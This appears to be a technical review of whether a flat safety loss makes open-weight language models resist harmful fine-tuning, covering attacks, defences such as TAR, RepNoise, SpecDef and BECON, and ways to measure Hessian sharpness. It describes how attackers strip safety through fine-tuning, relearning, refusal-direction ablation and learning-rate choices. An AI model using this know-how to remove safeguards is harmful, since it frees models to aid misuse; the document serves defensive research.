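# Whether the measured sharpness of the safety loss predicts resistance to harmful fine-tuning

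## What are a safety loss, its sharpness and resistance to fine-tuning?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that removes a language model's safety behaviour. It matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds). Anyone can download the weights and keep training them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. Some steer the model into a "flat" region, where small changes to the weights barely affect its safe behaviour, in the hope that an attacker will need to train for longer to remove that behaviour.

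In fine-tuning, a program measures how badly the model predicts a small batch of examples, then slightly adjusts every trainable weight in the direction that reduces the error. Each adjustment is a step, and the learning rate sets its size. Developers use the same procedure to make models safe. In refusal training, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals. In unlearning, they try to remove the harmful knowledge itself by training the model to do badly on topics such as dangerous biology while keeping its other abilities.

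A few dozen more training steps can undo either safety training or unlearning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights and no special defence, on harmful questions with harmful answers. At the highest learning rate they tried, over 60% of its answers were harmful after about 40 steps of six examples each, or about 240 examples. At the same rate, most of the unlearned models they tested scored above 60% again on a test of hazardous biology within 20 to 65 steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that as few as ten unrelated examples have been enough.

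The likely reason is that safety training leaves most of the model unchanged. Models learn their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on trillions of words. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards, so an attacker has little to teach the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, showed this without any fine-tuning. They deleted the direction of internal activity that carries refusal from the weights of a refusal-trained Llama, and the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark rose from 13% to 85%. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make an attack take more work. Durability,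 a safeguard's resistance to later fine-tuning, is therefore a matter of degree.

### Two losses on the same weights

A loss is a number that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative log of the probability the model gives to a target text, averaged over many examples. The *safety loss* is low when the model behaves safely. When the safe behaviour is refusal, its targets are refusals of harmful requests. In unlearning, it is the forget loss, which is low when the model does badly on the dangerous material. The attacker minimises the *attacker's loss*, whose targets are the harmful answers or the forgotten facts.

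The safety loss and the attacker's loss are exact opposites only in special cases, such as when an unlearning method maximises the prediction error on the same text the attacker will later train on. Otherwise, they can change by very different amounts. Suppose a model gives a refusal probability 0.9 and one particular harmful answer probability 0.001. The safety loss is about 0.11 and the attacker's loss about 6.9. If training raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.05 and lowers the refusal's to 0.85, the attacker's loss falls to 3.0, while the safety loss rises only to 0.16. Both losses can also rise together if the model starts to produce gibberish.

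Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tracked the safety loss and the attacker's loss separately in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. They gave Llama2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on a harmless task (judging the sentiment of film reviews) mixed with varying amounts of harmful data. The safety loss rose with the amount of harmful data. In a copy without safety training, it started high and stayed there whatever the mixture, though it should have kept rising if it were simply the opposite of the attacker's loss. When they fine-tuned on purely harmful data, the attacker's loss fell step by step, both on the training examples and on harmful examples the model had never seen. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also separates the two losses in its theory and sets a different upper bound on the curvature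 of each.

### Gradient, Hessian and sharpness

Suppose a model has a single weight w and a safety loss L(w) = ½aw², which is shaped like a bowl with its bottom at w = 0. The gradient is the slope at any point, aw, and the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, a. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005 in a flat bowl with a = 1, and by 0.5 in a sharp bowl with a = 100.

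With billions of weights the gradient becomes a list of slopes, one for each weight. The curvature becomes a square table, the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in the slope along weight i as weight j moves. For a small change δ of the weights θ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. At the bottom of a bowl g is zero, and the worst change of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the steepest-curving direction. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) defines sharpness as this eigenvalue. Other work changes the weights by a fixed amount and records how far the loss rises. Either number measures sharpness, and flatness is its opposite. A released model need not sit exactly at a minimum of its safety loss, though, and where it does not, the slope term can matter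 more than the curvature.

Curvature also limits the learning rate. On the one-weight bowl, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηa), so w approaches the minimum only if a is below 2/η. More generally, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* notes that the loss falls steadily as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η. The sharpness here is that of the loss the optimizer is minimising. For an attacker, that is the attacker's loss, so the limit does not depend on the sharpness of the safety loss.

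### Steps-to-break

*Steps-to-break* is the number of optimizer steps until a stated threshold of harmfulness or accuracy is crossed. Mathematicians call such a quantity a hitting time, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, write it down formally. An attack protocol A fixes the data, the optimizer, the learning-rate rule and which weights may move. For a threshold ε on the attacker's loss,

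τ(θ; A) = the first step t at which the expected loss is at or below ε,

and τ is infinite if that never happens. Without A the number has no meaning. If a defence is to hold against a whole family of attacks, the figure that counts is the smallest τ in the family.

Several things can distort the measurement, the simplest being that a run can end before the model crosses the threshold. If a run stops at step 510 without crossing it, the true number of steps is unknown but greater than 510. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained unlearned models at their lowest learning rate, they reported 510 steps for two methods, RMU and TAR. By then the RMU model had reached 56% accuracy, just short of the 60% threshold, while the TAR model had reached only 31%, up from 29%. Entering 510 for both in a correlation discards that difference.

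The learning rate matters even more. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues ran harmful fine-tuning on the undefended Llama and on released checkpoints of two defences, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful text, while TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and penalises the resulting harmfulness.

| Learning rate | Undefended | RepNoise | TAR |
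|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 293 | over 2,597 | over 2,597 |
| 0.000005 | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| 0.00001 | 63 | 130 | 76 |
| 0.00003 | 40 | 63 | 46 |

*Mean steps until more than 60% of answers were harmful.*

At the lowest learning rate, TAR appears to last almost nine times as long as no defence, or longer, since its runs are censored. At the highest, it lasts only six steps longer, which is less than the ten-step interval between checks. An attacker can choose the learning rate, so a test has to try a range of them and report the fastest break that leaves a working model. The defended checkpoints came from their original authors, so the columns may differ in more than the defence.

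A subtler problem is that models start from different scores. In the relearning tests, the undefended model began at 48% accuracy and one unlearned model at 20%, so the second had more than three times as far to go to reach 60%. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues work out a one-weight example in which every step multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)². The hitting time, the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε, is then log(starting loss/ε) divided by −2 log(1 − γ), rounded up. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005, a model that starts at a loss of 0.5 needs 22 steps and one that starts at 0.05 needs 11, although the curvature is the same. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues play the problem down because all the earlier methods reach the target eventually. That shows that the methods break, but a study of sharpness also has to establish how much of the difference in speed comes from the different starting points.

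Finally, the attack may ruin the model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues stop a run when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, has doubled. Their own defence, SpecDef, deliberately increases curvature, and at high settings its relearning runs end after ten steps with accuracy near 20%. If those ten steps were counted as the number needed to break the defence, SpecDef would look like the weakest defence of all, even though the attacker got no usable model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count such collapses as successes for the defence, though a patient attacker might find a way around it. The collapses need a separate column, especially because the harmfulness classifier in these experiments sometimes flagged garbled text as harmful.

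A model can also be useless before anyone attacks it. *HARC* (2026) measured attack success every 20 steps and found that it stayed at zero throughout the attack for one defence, but only because that model already refused nearly every input.

### How researchers test durability now

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, first released in February 2026) is the most systematic test so far. It covers nine attacks and 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some attacks train on harmful data, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Others train on harmless text to imitate accidental tampering. Three teach the model to comply whenever a set phrase appears, and one alters the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its weights.

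For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, an automatic search makes 40 attempts, varying the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024. It keeps the most harmful result among those where the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can select a badly damaged model. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

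The worst attack broke all 21 models, raising each above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates how compliant, specific and convincing the harmful answers are. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and the version defended with CRL reached 0.87. The version defended with TAR scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model, but TAR had lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18 before any attack.

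The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak version, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. A tuned version of the defence Booster cut harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under this weak attack, but no setting of either defence in that comparison brought harmfulness below 0.82 under the full LoRA attack.

This helps to explain a gap that Hossain and colleagues cite from the review by Casper and colleagues. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result that has survived testing by other teams is several hundred. For example, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to stay robust against its developers' own attempts to break it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight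 LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) then used several case studies to warn that such evaluations easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and urged researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threats. TamperBench reports harmfulness after the best attack but not the number of steps needed to reach a threshold, which makes it harder to use for relating sharpness to durability.

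### Three versions of the question

Suppose we measure the sharpness of two released models' safety losses before any attack, then run the same sweep of attacks on both. The question is whether the model with the flatter safety loss takes more steps to break, and by more than its starting score would predict.

Whether sharpness predicts resistance to harmful fine-tuning may depend on which two models are compared. Comparing checkpoints from one model's safety training is cleanest because they share an architecture and pretraining, though later checkpoints will often start with a lower safety loss as well as a different curvature. Comparing two defences applied to the same base model matches the choice a developer faces, but a defence that damages the model or makes it refuse everything can look durable whatever its curvature.

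Comparing across model families is even harder. The models differ in size, architecture and the scale of their weights, all of which can change a curvature measurement, and harmfulness scores are not quite comparable between models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 on average after attack and the 8B version scored 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were lower in quality. A link between flatness and durability could therefore hold among checkpoints of a single model without helping to choose between a Llama and a Qwen.

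## Why would a flat safety loss slow an attacker, and when would it not?

A flat safety loss should slow an attacker because the weights have to move further before the model stops behaving safely. But if the attacker's own loss is also flat, the attacker can take larger steps. A defence that flattens one loss may well flatten the other, so we can't tell from the theory whether a flatter model takes more steps to break.

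### Flatness and distance

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat unlearning as a game between a defender and an attacker who tries to restore the forgotten knowledge. The defender chooses the weights θ. The attacker then adds a change δ, of length at most ρ, that raises the forget loss as much as possible. The defender therefore wants weights whose worst neighbour is still good:

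min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ(θ + δ) + μ r(θ) },

where ℓ is the forget loss, r is the loss on material the model should keep, and μ sets how much that material counts.

Finding the worst δ exactly would cost too much, so sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) estimates it in one step. For a small change, ℓ(θ + δ) ≈ ℓ(θ) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the forget loss. Among all changes of length ρ, the one that points along g raises this expression most. Hence

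δ* = ρ g/‖g‖, and ℓ(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ(θ) + ρ‖g‖.

Under this approximation, SAM minimises the forget loss plus ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the forget loss and ‖g‖ is its steepness. Reducing the steepness requires the gradient of ‖g‖, which is Hv, where H is the Hessian, which describes the loss's curvature, and v = g/‖g‖ is the uphill direction. In practice, SAM updates θ using the gradient at θ + δ*, which is roughly g + ρHv, so it never has to compute H.

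Fan and colleagues conclude that this training drives Hv to zero and so flattens the forget loss, but that does not quite follow. If we ignore the retained material, training settles where g + ρHv = 0. Hv is zero there only if g is also zero, and then there is no uphill direction along which to measure curvature.

A safety loss with a small slope at the released weights can have any amount of sharpness, because the slope is zero at a minimum whatever the curvature. For example, if the loss is ½hx² with curvature h = 4, and x can change by at most ρ = 0.01, then at x = 0.1 the worst change raises the loss by 0.0042. The estimate ρ‖g‖, where g is the gradient, gives 0.004. At x = 0, the worst change raises the loss by 0.0002, but ρ‖g‖ is zero, as it would be for any h.

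Suppose the model counts as broken when this safety loss reaches 2. That happens at a distance of 1 when h = 4 and at a distance of 2 when h = 1. An attacker who moves 0.01 per step needs 100 steps in the sharp bowl and 200 in the flat one. The distance is proportional to 1/√h, so making the bowl four times flatter only doubles the number of steps. If the attacker doubles the learning rate and moves 0.02 per step, the flat bowl also takes 100 steps.

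With many weights, the breaking distance also depends on the direction of the attack. Suppose the safety loss has curvature 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4, which again gives a breaking distance of 1, but an attack along the flatter direction has to move the weights a distance of 4. The largest eigenvalue gives the shortest distance at which any attack could succeed. Real attacks may need to go much further because they follow the slope of the attacker's loss, which may not point in the direction where the safety loss curves most.

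### Real attackers break the assumptions

The min-max problem assumes that the attacker's loss is exactly the negative of the forget loss. If that were true, flatness would help more than the 100-step example suggests. The defended model would sit on top of a hill in the attacker's loss, where the slope is almost zero. Suppose an attacker starts 0.01 from the top and uses plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The model breaks after 118 steps if h = 4 and after 533 if h = 1, because the flatter hill is both wider and less steep. With four times the learning rate, the model with h = 1 still lasts 136 steps.

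Attackers usually minimise ordinary prediction error on the forgotten text instead. Fan and colleagues mostly use negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method whose loss on a passage is (2/β) log(1 + R^β). Here R is the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability before unlearning, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start of unlearning, a small increase in the passage's log-probability raises the forget loss and lowers the prediction error by the same amount. Once unlearning has lowered the log-probability by 50, with β at 0.1, the same small increase changes the forget loss only about 1/75 as much, but changes the prediction error as much as before. The forget loss is flat there because it has levelled off, and this does not reduce the slope of the prediction error that the attacker minimises.

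Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, 2025) use the same min-max problem to argue that weights in a wide minimum of the original training loss cannot also be in a wide minimum of the forget loss, and they recommend changing those weights first. But if two losses are exact negatives, their curvatures at any point have equal size and opposite sign, so a direction that is flat for one is flat for the other. No point can be a strict minimum of both, whatever the width of the minima. Malekmohammadi and colleagues tested their method by removing the effect of wrong labels from small image classifiers, and did not run a relearning attack.

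The min-max problem also assumes that the attacker stays within ρ, but real fine-tuning breaks that assumption almost at once. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01 because they found that 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. Their main model, Zephyr-7B-beta, has about seven billion weights. Adam, the optimizer family used in most fine-tuning, moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate on its first step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that step has a length of about 0.000001 × √7,000,000,000, or 0.08, which is eight times ρ. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it is more than eighty times ρ.

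SAM could still help if the flat region extends well beyond the radius used in training. Fan and colleagues found that SAM slowed relearning, but the min-max argument alone cannot explain why, because it covers only weight changes much smaller than those their attacks made.

### Flatness and step size

In the 100-step example, the attacker could cancel the defence by doubling the learning rate. The curvature of the attacker's own loss still limits that rate. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues express this curvature through a constant L, the fastest rate at which the slope of that loss can change. L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature, and the best safe learning rate for plain gradient descent is 1/L.

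Let D be the distance from the released weights to the attacker's solution. Plain gradient descent is then guaranteed to find a point with slope below ε within about

L²D²/ε² steps.

Nesterov's accelerated method has the best possible worst-case rate on bowl-shaped losses among methods that use only gradients. It is guaranteed to bring the loss within ε of its minimum after about

√(2LD²/ε) − 1 steps.

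If L quadruples, the guaranteed convergence time becomes 16 times longer for gradient descent and about twice as long for Nesterov's method. This is why SpecDef raises curvature. Rosati and colleagues think simple flattening is unlikely to work because it would allow larger stable learning rates, but they leave open that more selective flattening might give some resistance.

Suppose the attacker's loss is a quadratic bowl in two weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a learning rate of 1/100, one step removes all the error in the sharp direction. Each step removes only 1% of the remaining error in the flat direction, so a tenfold reduction there takes about 230 steps. If a defence flattens the sharp direction to a curvature of 10, the attacker can use a learning rate of 1/10. Each step then removes 10% of the remaining error in the flat direction, so the same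 reduction takes about 22 steps, roughly a tenth as many.

In these examples, the attack's speed depends on the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, rather than on the largest curvature alone. With curvatures of 100 and 10, the attack also takes about 22 steps, but with 100 and 0.1 it takes about 2,300. Flattening the sharpest direction therefore speeds the attack up, while flattening a direction that is already flat slows it down.

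Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build a defence on this ratio. Their theory covers an attacker who keeps the model's internal features fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of them. The defender looks for features that give the harmful task a much larger condition number than the raw data would, without raising it for a permitted task. If the two tasks' datasets vary most in the same directions, in the same order, no choice of features can raise one task's condition number and lower the other's. They also report that the method works on deep image networks, which their theory does not cover.

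Their argument rests on a standard guarantee that gradient descent with learning rate 1/(largest curvature) multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/κ per step. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits how slow the attack can be but does not prove that it will be slow. In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance only after 459 steps, twice as many as the flat direction takes. An attacker whose error lies entirely in the sharp direction needs only one step, although κ is still 100.

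### A gentle slope is different from a low curvature

Nguyen and colleagues add a condition to make slow training more likely. They derive a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss after a given number of steps, which is higher when κ is large and when the slopes along the attacker's path are small. Their defence, BECON, therefore tries to place the model on a plateau where the attacker's loss is high but its slope is gentle.

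BECON takes one trial step of length ρ down the slope of the attacker's loss and penalises the resulting drop in that loss. For small ρ, the drop is about ρ times the norm of the attacker's gradient. If the attacker's loss is the negative of the forget loss, this is the same penalty as SAM's. The distance argument and the convergence-rate argument therefore both imply that a small slope at the released weights should delay the attack, but they differ on curvature.

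A plateau also requires some curvatures to be very low. Under Nguyen and colleagues' assumptions, the squared slope of the attacker's loss is at least twice the smallest curvature times the loss's height above its minimum. If the loss is 5 above its minimum and the slope is 0.1, the smallest curvature is at most 0.001. This fits the two-weight bowl, where lowering the smallest curvature from 1 to 0.1 made the attack ten times longer.

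Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts of BECON separately on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning the safety-trained model on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful data. With ordinary safety training, 23.9% of the fine-tuned model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Adding the condition-number term lowered this to 20.1%, adding the plateau term lowered it to 10.4%, and adding both lowered it to 3.7%. The comparison suggests that slope matters more than conditioning, but it does not fully separate their effects, because BECON's condition-number term also changes slopes. It uses the largest and smallest gradient norms among parts of a batch in place of the largest and smallest curvatures.

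When the attacker had the weights and trained only on harmful data, the protection depended heavily on the learning rate. The share of harmful answers was 1% at 0.00001, 34% at 0.00005 and 55% at 0.0005. The last result was slightly worse than for the older defences TAR and RepNoise. Nguyen and colleagues expected the benefit to shrink this way because their lower bound falls as the learning rate or the number of steps increases.

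The choice of optimizer complicates the plateau argument. Nguyen and colleagues prove their bounds for plain gradient descent on the full dataset, where a gradient ten times smaller gives a step ten times smaller. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so it takes nearly the same steps if every gradient shrinks tenfold. The open-weight attacks on BECON used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and BECON still delayed them at low learning rates. Something other than gradient size must have contributed, perhaps the gradient's direction or how quickly it changed along the path. With Adam, high curvature can also help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues found that moderate increases in curvature sometimes made such attacks faster at first.

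A defence can increase the distance an attacker must move while also allowing larger steps. Suppose an attacker moves 0.01 per step at the largest stable learning rate and breaks the model at distance 1, after 100 steps. A defence then lowers the curvature of the safety loss along the attacker's route from 4 to 1, which doubles the distance. It also lowers the sharpest curvature of the attacker's loss tenfold, while leaving the slope along the route unchanged. The attack now takes 200 steps at the old learning rate, but only 20 at the new largest stable rate, where the attacker moves 0.1 per step. A test that used only the old learning rate would wrongly suggest that the defence slows the attacker.

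### Harmless fine-tuning that drifts into sensitive directions

People also damage a model's safety by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how this happens. Their safety loss measures how far the model's answers on safety-relevant prompts have drifted from those of the released model. They assume that the released model behaves ideally on these prompts, so the safety loss starts at its minimum. The Hessian of the loss at that minimum is the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities.

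If only a few directions affect safety, accidental damage ought to be rare. A random change to n weights puts, on average, a share d/n of its squared length into any d chosen directions. For 100 sensitive directions in a model with 1.7 billion weights, the share is about 0.00000006. Yet harmless fine-tuning often does weaken refusals. Springer and colleagues explain this with three conditions, which they call the alignment instability condition:

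1. Low-rank sensitivity: the safety loss is sharp in a few directions, each with curvature at least λ, and almost flat in all the others.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at first has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the fine-tuning gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, weighted by how sharp those directions are.

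The quartic law then comes from following the path of the weights for a short time t, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g, where g is now the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Their acceleration is Gg, where G is the Hessian of that loss. So

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Gg.

Initial orthogonality means that the term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. Curvature coupling means that the other term contributes at least ½γt² once each direction is weighted by the square root of its sharpness. The safety loss is half the square of this weighted distance, so it is at least γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16, so a model may seem unaffected for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

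A model with two weights, x and y, shows the mechanism. Let the safety loss be ½hx² and the fine-tuning loss be −y − cxy, with both weights starting at zero. At first, fine-tuning changes only y, which doesn't affect the safety loss. As y grows, the term cxy makes fine-tuning change x too. After time t, y is about t and x is about ½ct², so the safety loss is about hc²t⁴/8.

With c = 0.01, x reaches 1 after a time of about 14 and reaches 2 after 20. If the model again breaks when the safety loss reaches 2, reducing h from 4 to 1 makes it take about 41% longer to break. The same flattening doubled the time to break under a direct attack at constant speed. Halving the coupling c while keeping h = 4 also extends the time to 20. Flatness still helps in this account, but the number of steps needed to break the model grows only with the fourth root of 1/h, and a modest difference in coupling can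 outweigh a large difference in sharpness.

A deliberate attacker usually doesn't need to wait for this drift. If the fine-tuning gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start, the weights move along them in proportion to t, and the safety loss grows in proportion to t². Springer and colleagues treat this as the simpler case.

Springer and colleagues state the quartic law as λγ²t⁴ in their main text, but γ already includes the sharpness, and their appendix derives γ²t⁴. More seriously, their lower bound subtracts an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the proof does not establish the law.

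A small change to the two-weight example shows that the law can fail. Let the safety loss be ½h(x − ½cy²)². Its slope and Hessian at the released weights are unchanged, so all three conditions still hold. But the safest weights now lie along a curve that bends the same way as the fine-tuning path, and the safety loss grows only as t⁸. Springer and colleagues' appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate, provided the rotation is weak enough compared with the coupling. The sharpness of the released model is not enough to determine whether the rotation is that weak.

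Their experiments give more support to the role of direction than to the quartic law. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominate. This is partly a result of the method, since using one gradient per answer allows at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which is large when the weights have moved far along the sharp directions of F.

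With full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally higher for harmful datasets and for bad medical or financial advice than for harmless datasets. On Llama-3.2-3B, harmfulness started at 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. It rose to between 1.38 and 1.77 after training on harmless data, to 3.65 and 3.82 after the two kinds of bad advice, and to 4.51 after openly harmful data. A set of 100 ordinary instructions, which earlier researchers had picked for their tendency to break safety, raised harmfulness to 3.70, but the overlap did not clearly identify this set as dangerous. The overlap also did not track harmfulness when the model was trained with LoRA.

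For each of the two models, all the fine-tuning runs started from the same weights, so the sharpness was the same and only the data varied. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a flatter model would have lasted longer. Springer and colleagues also computed the overlap from the weight changes after fine-tuning, and did not measure the coupling because it would have taken too much computation. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly concludes that in harmless fine-tuning, the drift in refusals depends on both the sharpness of the leading Fisher directions and how far fine-tuning moves the weights along them.

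### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Which loss | Which direction | Which attacker | Effect of flattening on steps-to-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max and SAM (Fan and colleagues) | Safety loss | Steepest uphill direction at the released weights | Maximises the safety loss and stays within ρ | More steps |
| Convergence rate (Rosati and colleagues) | Attacker's loss | Sharpest direction | Uses gradients and the best stable learning rate | Fewer steps |
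| Condition number (Zheng and colleagues) | Attacker's loss | Sharpest and flattest directions | Trains a linear classifier by gradient descent | Fewer steps if the sharpest direction becomes flatter, more if the flattest does |
| Plateau (Nguyen and colleagues) | Attacker's loss | Slope along the attack path | Uses full-batch gradient descent at a stable learning rate | More steps if the slope becomes gentler |
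| Alignment instability (Springer and colleagues) | Safety loss, coupled to the fine-tuning loss | The few directions in which safety is sharp | Fine-tunes on unrelated data in very small steps | More steps, but only with the fourth root, and only if the coupling stays the same |

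## How is the sharpness of a safety loss measured in a language model?

A sharpness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which loss, which weights and which direction it refers to. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and, at four bytes each, take up nearly 200 million terabytes. Researchers instead multiply the Hessian by chosen vectors, without storing the matrix itself, or move the weights and measure how much the loss changes.

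A hypothetical model makes the measures easier to compare. It has seven billion weights and sits at the minimum of its safety loss, where the curvature is 100 in each of 100 directions and zero in all the others. We call this the concentrated loss.

### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

A Hessian-vector product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along a vector v. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) gives the standard formula,

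Hv = ∇(∇L · v).

A program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v and differentiates the result. This needs two backpropagation passes and about as much memory as an ordinary gradient.

Power iteration uses these products to find the largest eigenvalue. It starts from a random v, replaces v with Hv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Each round stretches v most along the direction of greatest curvature, so v turns towards that direction and vᵀHv approaches the eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 90, the part of v along the second eigenvector shrinks by a tenth each round relative to the part along the first, so reducing this ratio tenfold takes about 22 rounds.

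Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. If a safety loss has a maximum upward curvature of 20 and a maximum downward curvature of −50, the method returns −50. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) therefore uses the Lanczos algorithm, which combines the vectors from all the rounds and can pick out the largest positive eigenvalue. The paper ran 100 rounds in 32-bit arithmetic on models fine-tuned with LoRA, and found that about 500 training examples gave stable estimates.

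The cost is a matter of some disagreement. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, call the measurement prohibitive for large language models. The solvers can need hundreds of rounds and sometimes fail to converge, and the fast attention code in modern training software usually can't be differentiated twice. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid the second differentiation by comparing two ordinary gradients:

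Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

They applied this to models with up to 100 billion weights. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, one product took 22 seconds on eight GPUs, so 100 rounds would take about 37 minutes. That is too slow to repeat throughout training but practical for a single released model. Precision is a bigger worry. Granziol and Juarev put the typical error at around 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers often release weights.

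The trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues, is easier to estimate. If v is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of vᵀHv is the trace. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) draws one such vector for each batch of data and averages vᵀHv over the batches. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) uses 100 vectors whose entries are each +1 or −1. For the concentrated loss, the trace is 10,000. An estimate from a single vector with normally distributed entries would typically be off by about 14%, and an average over 100 such vectors by about 1.4%.

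But a trace of 10,000 could also come from ten million directions with a curvature of 0.001 each, and no attacker would be able to push that model out of its safe region with a small change to its weights. Negative curvatures also cancel positive ones, so a loss that curves strongly upward in some directions and downward in others can have a trace near zero.

### The rise in loss when the weights move

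Perturbation-based measures need no second derivatives. The worst-case version is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ).

The estimate that needs the least compute is SAM's single uphill step, which takes one gradient and one further evaluation of the loss. A better estimate takes several uphill steps and pulls the weights back whenever they move further than ρ from where they started. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used an algorithm that adjusts its own step size, and found that 20 steps were usually enough for its image and text classifiers. The search can only underestimate the true maximum, and a low figure may just mean that it got stuck on a plateau, where gradients are tiny.

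When the radius is small, the worst-case rise in the safety loss depends on the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian if the model is at a minimum, but mainly on the slope if it is not. The same formula can therefore measure curvature in one paper's model and slope in another's.

The average-case version adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and averages the rise in loss over many draws. Each draw needs only a forward pass and no gradient. The slope's effect averages to zero because the noise δ is as likely as −δ, which leaves about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. This measure therefore has the same weakness as the trace, and it also doesn't capture any slope that an attacker could follow.

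In a model with seven billion weights, noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights a total distance of about 84, roughly a hundred times as far as Adam's first step at a learning rate of 0.00001.

Adaptive sharpness scales each change by the size of the weight it applies to. With a radius of 0.01, a weight of 2 can move by about 0.02 and a weight of 0.02 by about 0.0002. The worst-case version limits the length of δ after dividing each entry by |w|, and the average-case version gives each weight noise of standard deviation ρ|w|. This scaling is meant to remove the effect of rescalings that change ordinary sharpness but leave every output the same. Both versions take about as much compute as the unscaled ones.

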